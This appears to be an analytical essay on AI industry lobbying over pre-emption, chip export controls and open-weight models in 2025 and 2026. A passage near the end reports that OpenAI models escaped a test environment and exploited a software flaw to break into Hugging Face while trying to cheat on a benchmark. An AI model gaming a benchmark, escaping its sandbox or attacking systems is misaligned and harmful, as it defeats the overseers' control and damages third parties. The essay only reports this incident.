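In December 2025 President Trump promised an order that would create "ONE RULE" for AI. Executive Order 14365 set up a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court, put some federal funding at risk, and asked officials to draft legislation that would override those laws, but it didn't repeal any of them. National Law Review pointed out that OpenAI had acknowledged, in a footnote to its March comment, that overriding state laws would require an act of Congress. The footnote shows that OpenAI knew the White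 House could not grant the central part of the trade it had proposed.

The trade association NetChoice, which represents Google, Meta and Amazon, shared the administration's view that a patchwork of state laws was among the greatest risks to American dominance in AI. While visiting Washington that month, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt and that a federal rule would be wiser. This is much better evidence for the theory than Nvidia's apparent silence in March, because he was objecting to laws that mostly applied to Nvidia's customers. His support for a federal rule looks less sincere after September 2026, when he told the Dreamforce audience that the country needed no new laws.

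### What developers would have to accept in 2026

In early June 2026 Trump signed another order, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. It resembled the testing part of OpenAI's 2025 proposal, but a company that took part would still have to follow state law.

Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. These would cover theft of unreleased weights, safety incidents, and the risk that a model used internally might evade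 oversight.

Much of the draft came from California's SB 53. It has the same revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of a catastrophe, but its penalty could reach $1 million a day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, while still letting state attorneys general enforce the new standards.

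For a large developer that already followed SB 53, the extra work would probably be modest, and it would no longer face the risk of new state requirements. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, objected to blocking new state requirements, arguing that the bill would turn today's minimum protections into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the bill's attention to catastrophe and loss of control but opposed overriding state laws.

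Application firms would get much less from this draft than developers. It would not override state laws on the use or deployment of AI, which are the ones most likely to apply to Uber or JPMorgan. Firms at different layers of the supply chain wanted relief from different laws, although their requests for "pre-emption" had looked alike in 2025.

That month Google published its own proposal, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which called for an industry-funded regulator supervised by a federal agency. Its examples of such bodies included state bar associations and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Frontier developers would have to join. They would publish safety frameworks, have an independent auditor check each year whether they followed them, and confirm before each major release that they had done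 the required testing. Once good standards existed, auditors could examine the models as well as the procedures.

This was a large change for Google, which had opposed SB 1047, a bill that also required outside audits. The change fits the prediction that closed-model developers will support testing and disclosure if a federal standard replaces state rules. It also fits strategic support, because by June 2026 several states had frontier safety laws and a bipartisan group in the House had a bill, so Google could no longer assume that the alternative was no rule.

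Some details would suit Google. Industry representatives would sit on the regulator's board alongside independent directors, and audit reports would stay confidential. A developer could respond to an auditor's findings before the report became final. Google also wanted to replace the 10²⁶-operation threshold with a test of what a model can do. This could extend the rules to competitors that build dangerous models with less computing power, which some critics of SB 53 had also asked for. Google's own paper says most frontier developers already have safety frameworks, so the new duties would probably not drive any established rival out of the market.

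The Senate was considering a tougher bill. Stan (2026), summarising a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that negotiators wanted developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court, and would override state AI laws. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was leading the talks with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published a text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

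| Proposal | What would happen to state laws | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's comment, March 2025 | Override frontier security rules for participating firms | Volunteer for testing |
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Suspend most AI laws for ten years | Nothing new |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Less AI funding for states with burdensome rules | Nothing new |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding threats | Nothing new |
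| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Override laws on model development for three years | Publish and follow safety frameworks |
| Google's proposal, June 2026 | Federal lead on frontier safety | Join a regulator and undergo yearly audits |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override state AI laws | Design against catastrophe and accept that the government may block a model |

A company that favours pre-emption could therefore be asking for almost no regulation or for more than any state has imposed, depending on the duties that accompany it. The Senate's proposed power to block models would also be the first of these proposals to noticeably threaten Nvidia's sales, since a blocked model would no longer need chips to serve the public.

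### Lobbying money

Lobbying spending shows how much firms care about federal policy, but it is much less useful for working out what they want, because firms don't have to state in their quarterly filings which side they took. The filings do name the lobbyists and the parts of government they contacted. For the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic listed cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Those topics don't show that the two companies had disagreed about pre-emption.

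The table combines Stan's figures with Dinesh's, which come from the research group OpenSecrets. A dash means that neither gives a figure.

| Firm | Total spending, 2020 to mid-2025 | AI bills lobbied on in 2024 | Spending, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $90.9 million | 11 | $5.99 million |
| Amazon | $84.5 million | 7 | — |
| Google | $58.2 million | 22 | — |
| Microsoft | $44.2 million | 30 | — |
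| OpenAI | $2.6 million | 9 | $1.20 million |
| Nvidia | $2.2 million | 1 | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $1.4 million | 4 | $1.97 million |
| Oracle | — | — | About $2 million |

Dinesh counted a bill as AI-related only if its title mentioned artificial intelligence, AI, algorithms or deepfakes. This would exclude a defence bill with a section on AI, or a chip bill that never used the term, so the count may understate Nvidia's activity in particular. The older totals for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft also include lobbying on taxes, privacy, competition and many other issues, so they can't show how much those companies spent lobbying on AI.

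OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They spent about $37 million in total since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

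These figures and Stan's both show rapid growth, but they don't quite match. A 22% rise to $7.5 million implies that the three spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Stan's figures add up to $4.4 million. The difference may come from outside lobbying firms, whose fees can appear both in their own filings and in their clients'.

Lobbying spending only loosely follows a firm's place in the supply chain. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic, a model developer, spent almost the same amount as Oracle, mainly a cloud company, and OpenAI spent almost the same as Nvidia. Relative to revenue, the developers spent far more than Nvidia. Anthropic's lobbying in the first half of 2026 was about 0.02% of its revenue, while Nvidia's was nearer 0.001%, based on its sales later in the year. The baseline explains this difference well, because most of the proposed rules would apply to developers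 directly. Nvidia also had a cheaper way to make its case, since its chief executive could speak to the president in person.

### Campaign money

Political donations reveal more, because the groups that receive them usually state their policy goals. Leading the Future is a super PAC, which means it can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, nearly three times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to September 2026. Its main backers were the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The AI search company Perplexity also supported it.

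Leading the Future wanted a single national framework in place of state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly.

Meta set up its own committees focused on state politics, the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California, and put tens of millions of dollars into each. Meta wanted Congress to override state laws but couldn't count on it, and electing friendlier state legislators might achieve much the same thing.

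Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which wants transparency rules for AI companies and controls on chip exports. The group opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger protections. One of its leaders is Carson, so at least one critic of the Great American AI Act's pre-emption clause had another organisation that had taken money from a frontier developer. He may well have held the same view without that funding.

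Steinhauser exaggerated when he told POGO that all of the money was on the side of no regulation, as Anthropic's donation alone shows. But the sums that Leading the Future and Meta announced at the start were several times larger than that donation.

A firm's place in the supply chain predicts some of these choices. Perplexity builds on models and benefits when they are cheap, and Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many firms that do the same. But the sharpest conflict was within the model layer, between Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman's donation was personal and doesn't commit OpenAI, but the two companies had also disagreed in their written comments a year earlier, when neither had a campaign group to support, even though they sold much the same product to many of the same customers.

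## Chip export controls, 2025 to 2026

Nvidia and some of its largest customers disagreed over chip exports, which makes the dispute a good test of whether a firm's place in the supply chain affects its politics. The dispute is weaker evidence of firms' views on catastrophic risk, because the United States limits chip sales to China for several reasons.

One reason for chip export controls is the danger of the models themselves, since fewer developers can train a frontier model when accelerators are hard to get. Anthropic asked for tighter controls in its March 2025 comment, where it also presented its findings on biological weapons. Supporters in Congress talk more about rivalry with China and its armed forces. Controls on sales to China do not limit what American developers may train.

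Others treat the controls as trade policy. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the White House adviser David Sacks, who wanted officials to ask of every proposed control, "What maximizes our global market share?" A rule that keeps the best chips from Chinese frontier developers is partly catastrophic risk regulation, but the GAIN AI Act, which split the industry in 2025, barely qualifies because it concerns which customers a chip company serves first.

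By then federal policy had already changed direction several times. The Trump administration rescinded the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration had also halted AI chip exports to China in April, but three months later assured Nvidia that the company could resume shipping the H20, a processor designed to stay within American limits.

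### First refusal for American buyers

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have given American customers priority in buying chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, which it passed on 9 October 2025, but the House version had no equivalent. Legislators often attach measures that might not pass alone to the defence bill, because Congress passes one every year.

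The act applied when a company sought a licence to sell advanced AI chips to a "country of concern", a group of about two dozen that includes China. Suppose Nvidia had agreed to sell 10,000 chips to a firm in Shanghai. According to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), Nvidia would have had to certify that it had announced the sale publicly and given American buyers a right of first refusal, meaning the chance to buy the chips instead. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for those chips and could not reasonably foresee the sale causing one in the next 12 months. A backlog meant orders that the company couldn't fill within normal commercial delivery times.

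The bill also exempted trusted American cloud operators so that they could more easily equip their own data centres abroad. This is close to what economic theory predicted large cloud companies would ask for.

The Commerce Department could still license the deal if no American wanted the 10,000 chips and Nvidia could make the other two statements, so the act did not forbid any sale outright. Supporters described its purpose similarly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) quotes one summary of the bill, "serve American buyers first", and reports that supporters expected it to ease shortages at home.

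### Why Nvidia's customers wanted it

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had endorsed the act publicly and Amazon had backed it privately. Anthropic also supported it, Nvidia opposed it, and Google and Meta took no public position, according to *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*, Outlook Business' summary of the report. Amazon and Microsoft depend heavily on Nvidia, so opposing Nvidia carried some risk for them.

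A small example shows what they stood to gain. Suppose Nvidia can make 40 chips. At a price of P, American buyers want 100 − P chips and Chinese buyers want 80 − P. If Nvidia charges 70, American buyers take 30 chips and Chinese buyers take 10, so demand equals supply.

Now suppose Nvidia charges 60, perhaps to stay on good terms with its customers. At that price Americans want 40 chips and Chinese firms want 20, but Nvidia has only 40 to sell. If it fills two-thirds of every order, Americans get about 26.7 chips and Chinese firms about 13.3. With a right of first refusal, Americans can take all 40.

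| Situation | Price | Chips to US buyers | Chips to Chinese buyers | Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High price, no queue | 70 | 30 | 10 | 2,800 |
| Lower price, every order cut by a third | 60 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 2,400 |
| Lower price, Americans served first | 60 | 40 | 0 | 2,400 |
| No sales to China allowed | 60 | 40 | 0 | 2,400 |

The right of first refusal gets American buyers 50% more chips at the same price per chip. But the right is valuable only while there is a queue for chips. If Nvidia raised its price to 70, Americans would want no more than the 30 chips they were already getting, and Nvidia could sell the rest to China.

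In the example, Nvidia's revenue is the same whether it shares out the chips or serves Americans first, so its opposition has to come from something the example leaves out. Chinese customers who always came last would have a good reason to switch to Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, and Nvidia might never win them back. Nvidia would also have had to predict its backlog a year ahead, and regulators could have disputed the prediction afterwards. A complete ban on sales to China would directly reduce Nvidia's revenue by 400, or about 14%, compared with the high-price case, and American buyers would pay 60 instead of 70.

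A cloud company can gain from a rule that its chip supplier opposes, even though the two sell complementary products and usually want each other to prosper. The simple baseline predicts Nvidia's opposition but does not explain why Microsoft and Amazon would get involved. Their support for the rule is some of the better evidence that a firm's layer of the supply chain matters.

Amazon's and Microsoft's push for priority access to chips would be stronger evidence if the companies had clearly been short of chips. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* describes priority access as the benefit to them, but both had recently told investors about a different shortage. On 29 October, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the company had been short of space or power for its processors over the past few years, and not really of the processors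 themselves. On an earnings call the next day, Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said "maybe the bottleneck is power" and added that it might move to chips at some point.

Priority could still have insured against a later shortage. The exemption for data centres abroad would have helped even without a shortage. Amazon and Microsoft would also benefit if Alibaba and Tencent had fewer good chips, because the four companies compete for cloud customers in Asia.

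Both companies may also have been worried about Chinese military use of American chips. Their support for GAIN is weak evidence of this, because the act would have let Nvidia sell a licensed chip to a Chinese buyer once American buyers had turned it down. Support for a rule that tracked chips after sale would be stronger evidence, since tracking does little to get the companies chips sooner.

Google designs its own accelerators, so it gains less than Microsoft from a better place in the queue for Nvidia's chips, which explains its silence. Meta's stance is harder to explain, because the theory predicted its support. Meta buys large numbers of Nvidia's chips and competes with Chinese developers of open-weight models.

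### The case against the act

By September 2025, Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure, according to the law firm Akin's note *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration wanted American chips to dominate world markets and thought the act would get in the way. It also worried that the act might conflict with its recent deals on chip sales to China. Sacks argued that Chinese chipmakers were improving quickly and that Huawei would fill the orders American firms lost because of paperwork. Some officials also pointed out that the Commerce Department already had the power to control exports.

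In the CSIS commentary, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell called the act protectionism because it would ration even older chips that the government had allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Some of the act's supporters partly conceded this by talking openly about protecting American market interests.

Howell also argued that American buyers faced no shortage. He cited Nvidia's statement that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and Michael Kratsios, a White House official, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Neither source is independent, since Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China and the White House wanted more exports. The remarks by Jassy and Hood are better evidence, because both were talking to investors and what they said weakened the case for a bill their own companies supported.

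If there was no shortage, though, the act should have done less damage than its critics feared, because Nvidia would have had no backlog to report and few American buyers would have used their right of first refusal. The remaining costs would have come from delay and uncertainty, which are the subject of the Brookings commentary.

It argued that a foreign buyer would offer less for chips if an American buyer could take them at the last moment, and that the public notices would show foreign chipmakers which deals to compete for. It also objected to the wording, since "commercially standard" delivery times are open to dispute and a backlog can arise because a factory that Nvidia doesn't own falls behind. A regulator looking back at a shortage might decide that Nvidia should have foreseen it.

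These are sensible objections, and Congress could have dealt with some of them by defining a backlog more precisely. Brookings disclosed that Amazon and Microsoft were among its donors, but it argued against a bill that both companies supported, so their money doesn't seem to have influenced its conclusion.

Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill in December 2025. The same month, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China.

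### The H200 licences and the bills of 2026

Huang had lobbied for the H200 decision for months, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. About a quarter were for Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. A New York Times investigation found that other approved firms had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's armed forces.

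None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Its latest forecast also assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips there, so Nvidia was defending a market where it was selling very little. It may have cared more about future sales, or about preventing rules that would be hard to repeal.

Several members of Congress wanted to take the decision on chip exports away from the administration. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported at least four chip export bills in November.

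| Bill | What it would do | Who would bear most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips | Chip companies |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track advanced chips to prevent smuggling | Chip companies |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Makers of that equipment |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend controls to chips that Chinese firms use through the cloud | Cloud providers |

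The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the first three earlier in 2026, and senators then considered them for the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026), a former congressional staff member called Nvidia the biggest opponent of the OVERWATCH and Chip Security acts. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that includes Nvidia, also opposed the measures, arguing that they could make American companies less competitive.

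The staff member didn't name Nvidia as the main opponent of the Match Act. That act would not bind Nvidia, and it might help the company because its Chinese rivals need foreign equipment to make advanced chips. The baseline and the theory of raising rivals' costs therefore both predict that Nvidia would oppose the act less. The Remote Access Security Act would be a useful test for cloud companies because it would restrict their own sales, whereas they could support the GAIN AI Act without losing much themselves.

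Evidence of smuggling has weakened Nvidia's case against chip tracking. The company and Huang had maintained that nobody was smuggling its chips into China, until the Justice Department brought indictments over smuggling in 2025. On 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. He also said Nvidia had followed export law, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by the company. Nvidia may not have known about the smuggling when it denied it, but it had a strong reason not to look hard, and legislators who relied on its denial would have been misled about whether the Chip Security Act was needed.

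### What the scandal changed

In late October 2026 White House officials gave congressional staff their views on export measures under consideration for a package of annual legislation, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*. Serious talks had therefore begun before Congress could react to the New York Times's 29 October report of Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

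The scandal made it harder to side with Nvidia. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the same day House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said there was a growing consensus in Congress for limiting chip exports to China. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that the White House was the main obstacle and would now face consequences for backing Nvidia against Congress. His group favours the bills and shares a leader, Brad Carson, with the Anthropic-funded Public First Action, so MacKenzie had an interest in making the bills sound likely to pass.

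On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its own interim rule. Politico reported that the rule closed China's "backdoor" to Nvidia's chips and that the White House had stepped in beforehand. An agency can rewrite its own rule much more easily than Congress can repeal a law, so the rule let the administration respond to the scandal while keeping more control of the policy than the OVERWATCH Act would have left it.

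A week later Nvidia reinstated Huang, after Trump had lobbied its directors. Trump was still a powerful ally for the company, but his position was weaker because Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. A bill that the White House blocked in December could now return in January with more support. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might have to bargain. The bargaining was still going on in early December.

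None of this made the bills better or worse policy. Castro (2026), who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* that sweeping new restrictions would weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors. Castro wanted the government to focus on targeted enforcement instead. The argument is reasonable where the problem is smuggling or a bad licensing decision. It is less persuasive if the aim is to limit Chinese frontier developers' computing power, since legal sales also increase it.

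### How Nvidia and AMD lobbied

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run a campaign costing nearly $10.5 million to keep the industry able to sell technology to China, according to the CBS News investigation *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (1 December 2026). Teter was a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association and helped direct its lobbying. CBS's sources said he spoke several times a day with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

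The $10.5 million was for an industry campaign, so it doesn't measure Nvidia's own spending. It is more informative in one way, because CBS identified a person who helped set the trade association's direction, and his employer. Trade associations usually hide which members want what. Nvidia's own quarterly lobbying reports would have made it look much less active than it was.

AMD also sells accelerators and received some of the licences for China, so it had a similar but smaller interest in keeping exports open. It left little public record of lobbying on these bills. AMD may have cared less because it sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, or it may have left the lobbying to Nvidia and the association, since it also benefits if Nvidia wins looser rules.

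### OpenAI changes its position twice

Economic theory predicted that closed-model developers would support export limits, and Anthropic has consistently done so. It backed several of the 2026 bills and in September left a major technology trade group that was trying to soften them, as Stan reported in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (2026). Leaving a trade group shows a firm's position more clearly than most statements do, because the firm gives up influence and can no longer let the group speak for it.

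OpenAI's position on export controls changed over this period. In March 2025 it told the administration it supported "strict export controls" on China. In October 2025 it asked the White House to relax some export rules for AI safety testing. A policy framework it published in June 2026 had one line about strengthening export controls and did not mention China. By October 2026, congressional aides and lobbyists were telling Politico that OpenAI had stopped pushing for limits. Supporters of the bills had been counting on its help.

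Even some OpenAI staff seem to have been unsure of the company's position. In a company Slack channel, Noam Brown, a senior research scientist, shared a news story about the change and asked, "What is our policy on chip exports?" The Information reported this in *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy*.

One explanation is that OpenAI had become more dependent on Nvidia, which gave it good reason to avoid a public fight with the chipmaker. In February 2026 Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI. In August Nvidia agreed to be the only chip supplier for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI will lease, and to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase. Anthropic may have had more freedom because its main suppliers include Amazon and Google, which both design chips.

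The other explanation is political. A lobbyist told Politico that there was "no appetite to challenge the president", who was close to Huang and wanted fewer limits on exports.

OpenAI's next move fits the political explanation better. By 13 November it was supporting the congressional effort to restrict China's access to AI chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026). OpenAI still had its contracts with Nvidia after those three weeks, but Huang had just resigned and Republican leaders were moving towards new limits, so it was much safer to support restrictions. Nvidia was also less able to punish a customer while it was looking for a chief executive, so the two explanations can't be separated completely.

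Vormedal and Meckling's idea of strategic support describes this behaviour well. OpenAI was a closed-model developer with Chinese competitors throughout. Its place in the supply chain can therefore explain why it might want export controls, but not why it backed them in March 2025, had gone quiet by October 2026 and backed them again in November.

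## The July 2026 letter on open-weight models

In July 2026, as officials in Washington considered limiting which Chinese models American companies could use, more than 270 companies and organisations signed an open letter defending open-weight models. The signatories come from every layer of the supply chain, so the list is a direct test of the prediction that chip, cloud and application companies will oppose limits on releasing weights and sellers of closed models will support them.

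### Kimi K3, talk of a ban and a break-in

The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed in Froman's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called it the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese model. American businesses were already turning to Chinese models because they cost less.

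Some officials had long wanted to stop this. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List in 2025, which would have cut off American access to them without a licence. The White House also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked both ideas, but some of them had since left, and K3 revived the discussion. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed-model developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

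He had some grounds for saying so. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. One OpenAI executive spoke of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026).

In the same week, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that they had escaped from a test environment and exploited an unknown software flaw while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a model from a leading American developer, but the model's safeguards interfered, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face then ran GLM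 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

Both sides of the debate over open-weight models could cite this incident. The victim had needed a Chinese open model to defend itself, but OpenAI could at least pause or restrict the models responsible because they were closed.

### What the signatories asked for

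The letter, dated 24 July, is three pages long and doesn't mention China or Moonshot. In the version on Nvidia's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argue that open weights lower costs, prevent customers from being tied to one supplier, and create competition among chip, cloud and application companies as well as model developers.

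The signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of the weights once it releases them, and modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect. This is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, because a defender who finds a flaw first can often fix it. The letter doesn't discuss biological weapons, where finding a weakness first may be of little use.

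The letter also doesn't specify which restrictions would be premature, so a company could sign it and later support mandatory testing, or even a ban on publishing models above some level of capability. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) called the text vague enough to read in several ways.

The passage on distillation is more specific. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which takes much less computing than starting from scratch. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission. In April 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign firms of exploiting American models, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese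 companies 'exploiting' AI models*. In July he said that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's model Fable in this way, which Moonshot denied.

Kratsios objected only to certain kinds of distillation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration accepted small-scale or authorised distillation but considered it theft when large, covert operations used fraudulent accounts or broke a developer's terms. The signatories similarly defended distillation as a widely used technique, while calling for targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction.

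Distillation makes models easier to imitate, which by Teece's argument should shift profits towards the owners of chips, data centres and customer relationships. So Nvidia, Microsoft and ServiceNow have a commercial reason to keep the rules on distillation narrow, while Anthropic has one to want them strict.

### Who signed

The table sorts the 25 original signatories, and some of those that had joined by 3 August, by their main business. On that date, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories.

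| Layer or group | Signed on 24 July | Examples of later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell | AMD, Intel, Groq, SambaNova, Lenovo |
| Cloud | Microsoft, IBM | Amazon, CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius |
| Closed frontier models | None | Google, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| Other models, mostly open-weight | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Reflection | AI21, Cohere, Liquid AI, Nous Research |
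| Applications and other users of AI | Box, CrowdStrike, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Atlassian, Notion, SAP, Uber, Workday |
| Sharing and ranking models | Hugging Face, Arena | LM Studio, Ollama |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | ARK Invest, General Catalyst |
| Non-profits and associations | American Innovators Network, Linux Foundation, Mozilla | EleutherAI, Open Compute Project Foundation |

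None of the first 25 signatories was a leading developer of closed frontier models, as the theory of complements predicts. Microsoft does offer OpenAI's models to its cloud customers, so Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) wasn't quite right to claim that none of them sold access to such a model. Despite its investment in OpenAI, Microsoft shepherded the letter, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. It seems to have expected to gain more from cheap models in its other businesses than it would lose through OpenAI.

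The simple baseline explains more of the list than it might seem to. A ban on hosting or using Chinese models would have directly bound American cloud and application companies, such as Replit, which sells software that writes code. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), Replit's head of AI, Michele Catasta, said K3 was "pretty exceptional" at design in the company's early tests and welcomed the pressure that Chinese models put on prices. Replit was therefore defending both a product it might want to use and a cheaper complement.

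The chipmakers' signatures are better evidence for the theory. Nvidia publishes some models of its own, so a broad limit on releasing weights could have applied to it. But AMD and Intel also signed, and almost none of the proposals under discussion would have applied to them.

The signatures of Meta and Mistral are harder to explain, because a ban on Chinese models alone would have removed some of their strongest competitors. They may have expected limits on Chinese models to spread to other open models. Mistral, as a French company, had an extra reason to dislike a rule based on nationality.

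By August, most signatories made applications or software tools. Later signatures are weaker evidence of a firm's views than early ones, because a small software firm risked almost nothing by signing after Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta had. Besides Anthropic, the main well-known companies that didn't sign were Oracle and Salesforce. Salesforce did join an alliance that Nvidia set up to promote open security tools, so its absence from the letter probably isn't strong evidence that it disagreed.

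Amazon had signed by 2 August, although it owns a large stake in Anthropic. Its signature fits the prediction for a cloud company and shows that an ownership stake doesn't make two firms take the same side.

### Why Google and OpenAI signed

Google and OpenAI joined the letter over the weekend after it came out. If closed-model developers gain from limits on open weights, we would expect both companies not to have joined.

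OpenAI gave up very little by signing the letter, which commits signatories to nothing. It joined with little publicity, days after warning policymakers about open-weight models. Its spokesperson had already told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework. A company could believe that, sign the letter and still lobby for strict rules. Not signing would have hurt OpenAI more, since Sacks was already attacking the closed-model developers and Nvidia was both a supplier to OpenAI and a large investor in it.

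Both companies also publish open-weight models. OpenAI released some in 2025, and its *Open weights and AI for all* repeated the company's earlier view that choosing between open and closed models was a "false choice". But OpenAI earns its money mainly from closed models, and a ban on Chinese models would have helped its open models as well as its closed ones. Its open releases could explain why it opposed limits on all open-weight models, but not why it would object to a ban on Chinese ones.

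Google's signature is easier to believe. It regularly publishes open models, and its cloud business benefits when customers run other companies' models on it. According to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, Google executives were among those who feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House to restrict their Chinese rivals. They worked on a counter-argument with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. If the report is right, Google had taken a side before it signed. Google is active in every layer of the supply chain, so the prediction that it would act as a closed-model developer was always weak.

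SpaceX may be changing sides in a more practical way, by becoming an open-weight developer. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported that Elon Musk endorsed the letter before the company signed it. SpaceX also plans to publish the weights of its Grok models, and if it does, the theory predicts that it will oppose limits.

Even with these explanations, the prediction failed. Four closed-model developers could have publicly supported limits on open weights while the White House was considering some, and none did. They may have asked for restrictions in private, as the New York Times reported of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the theory was supposed to predict what firms would say publicly.

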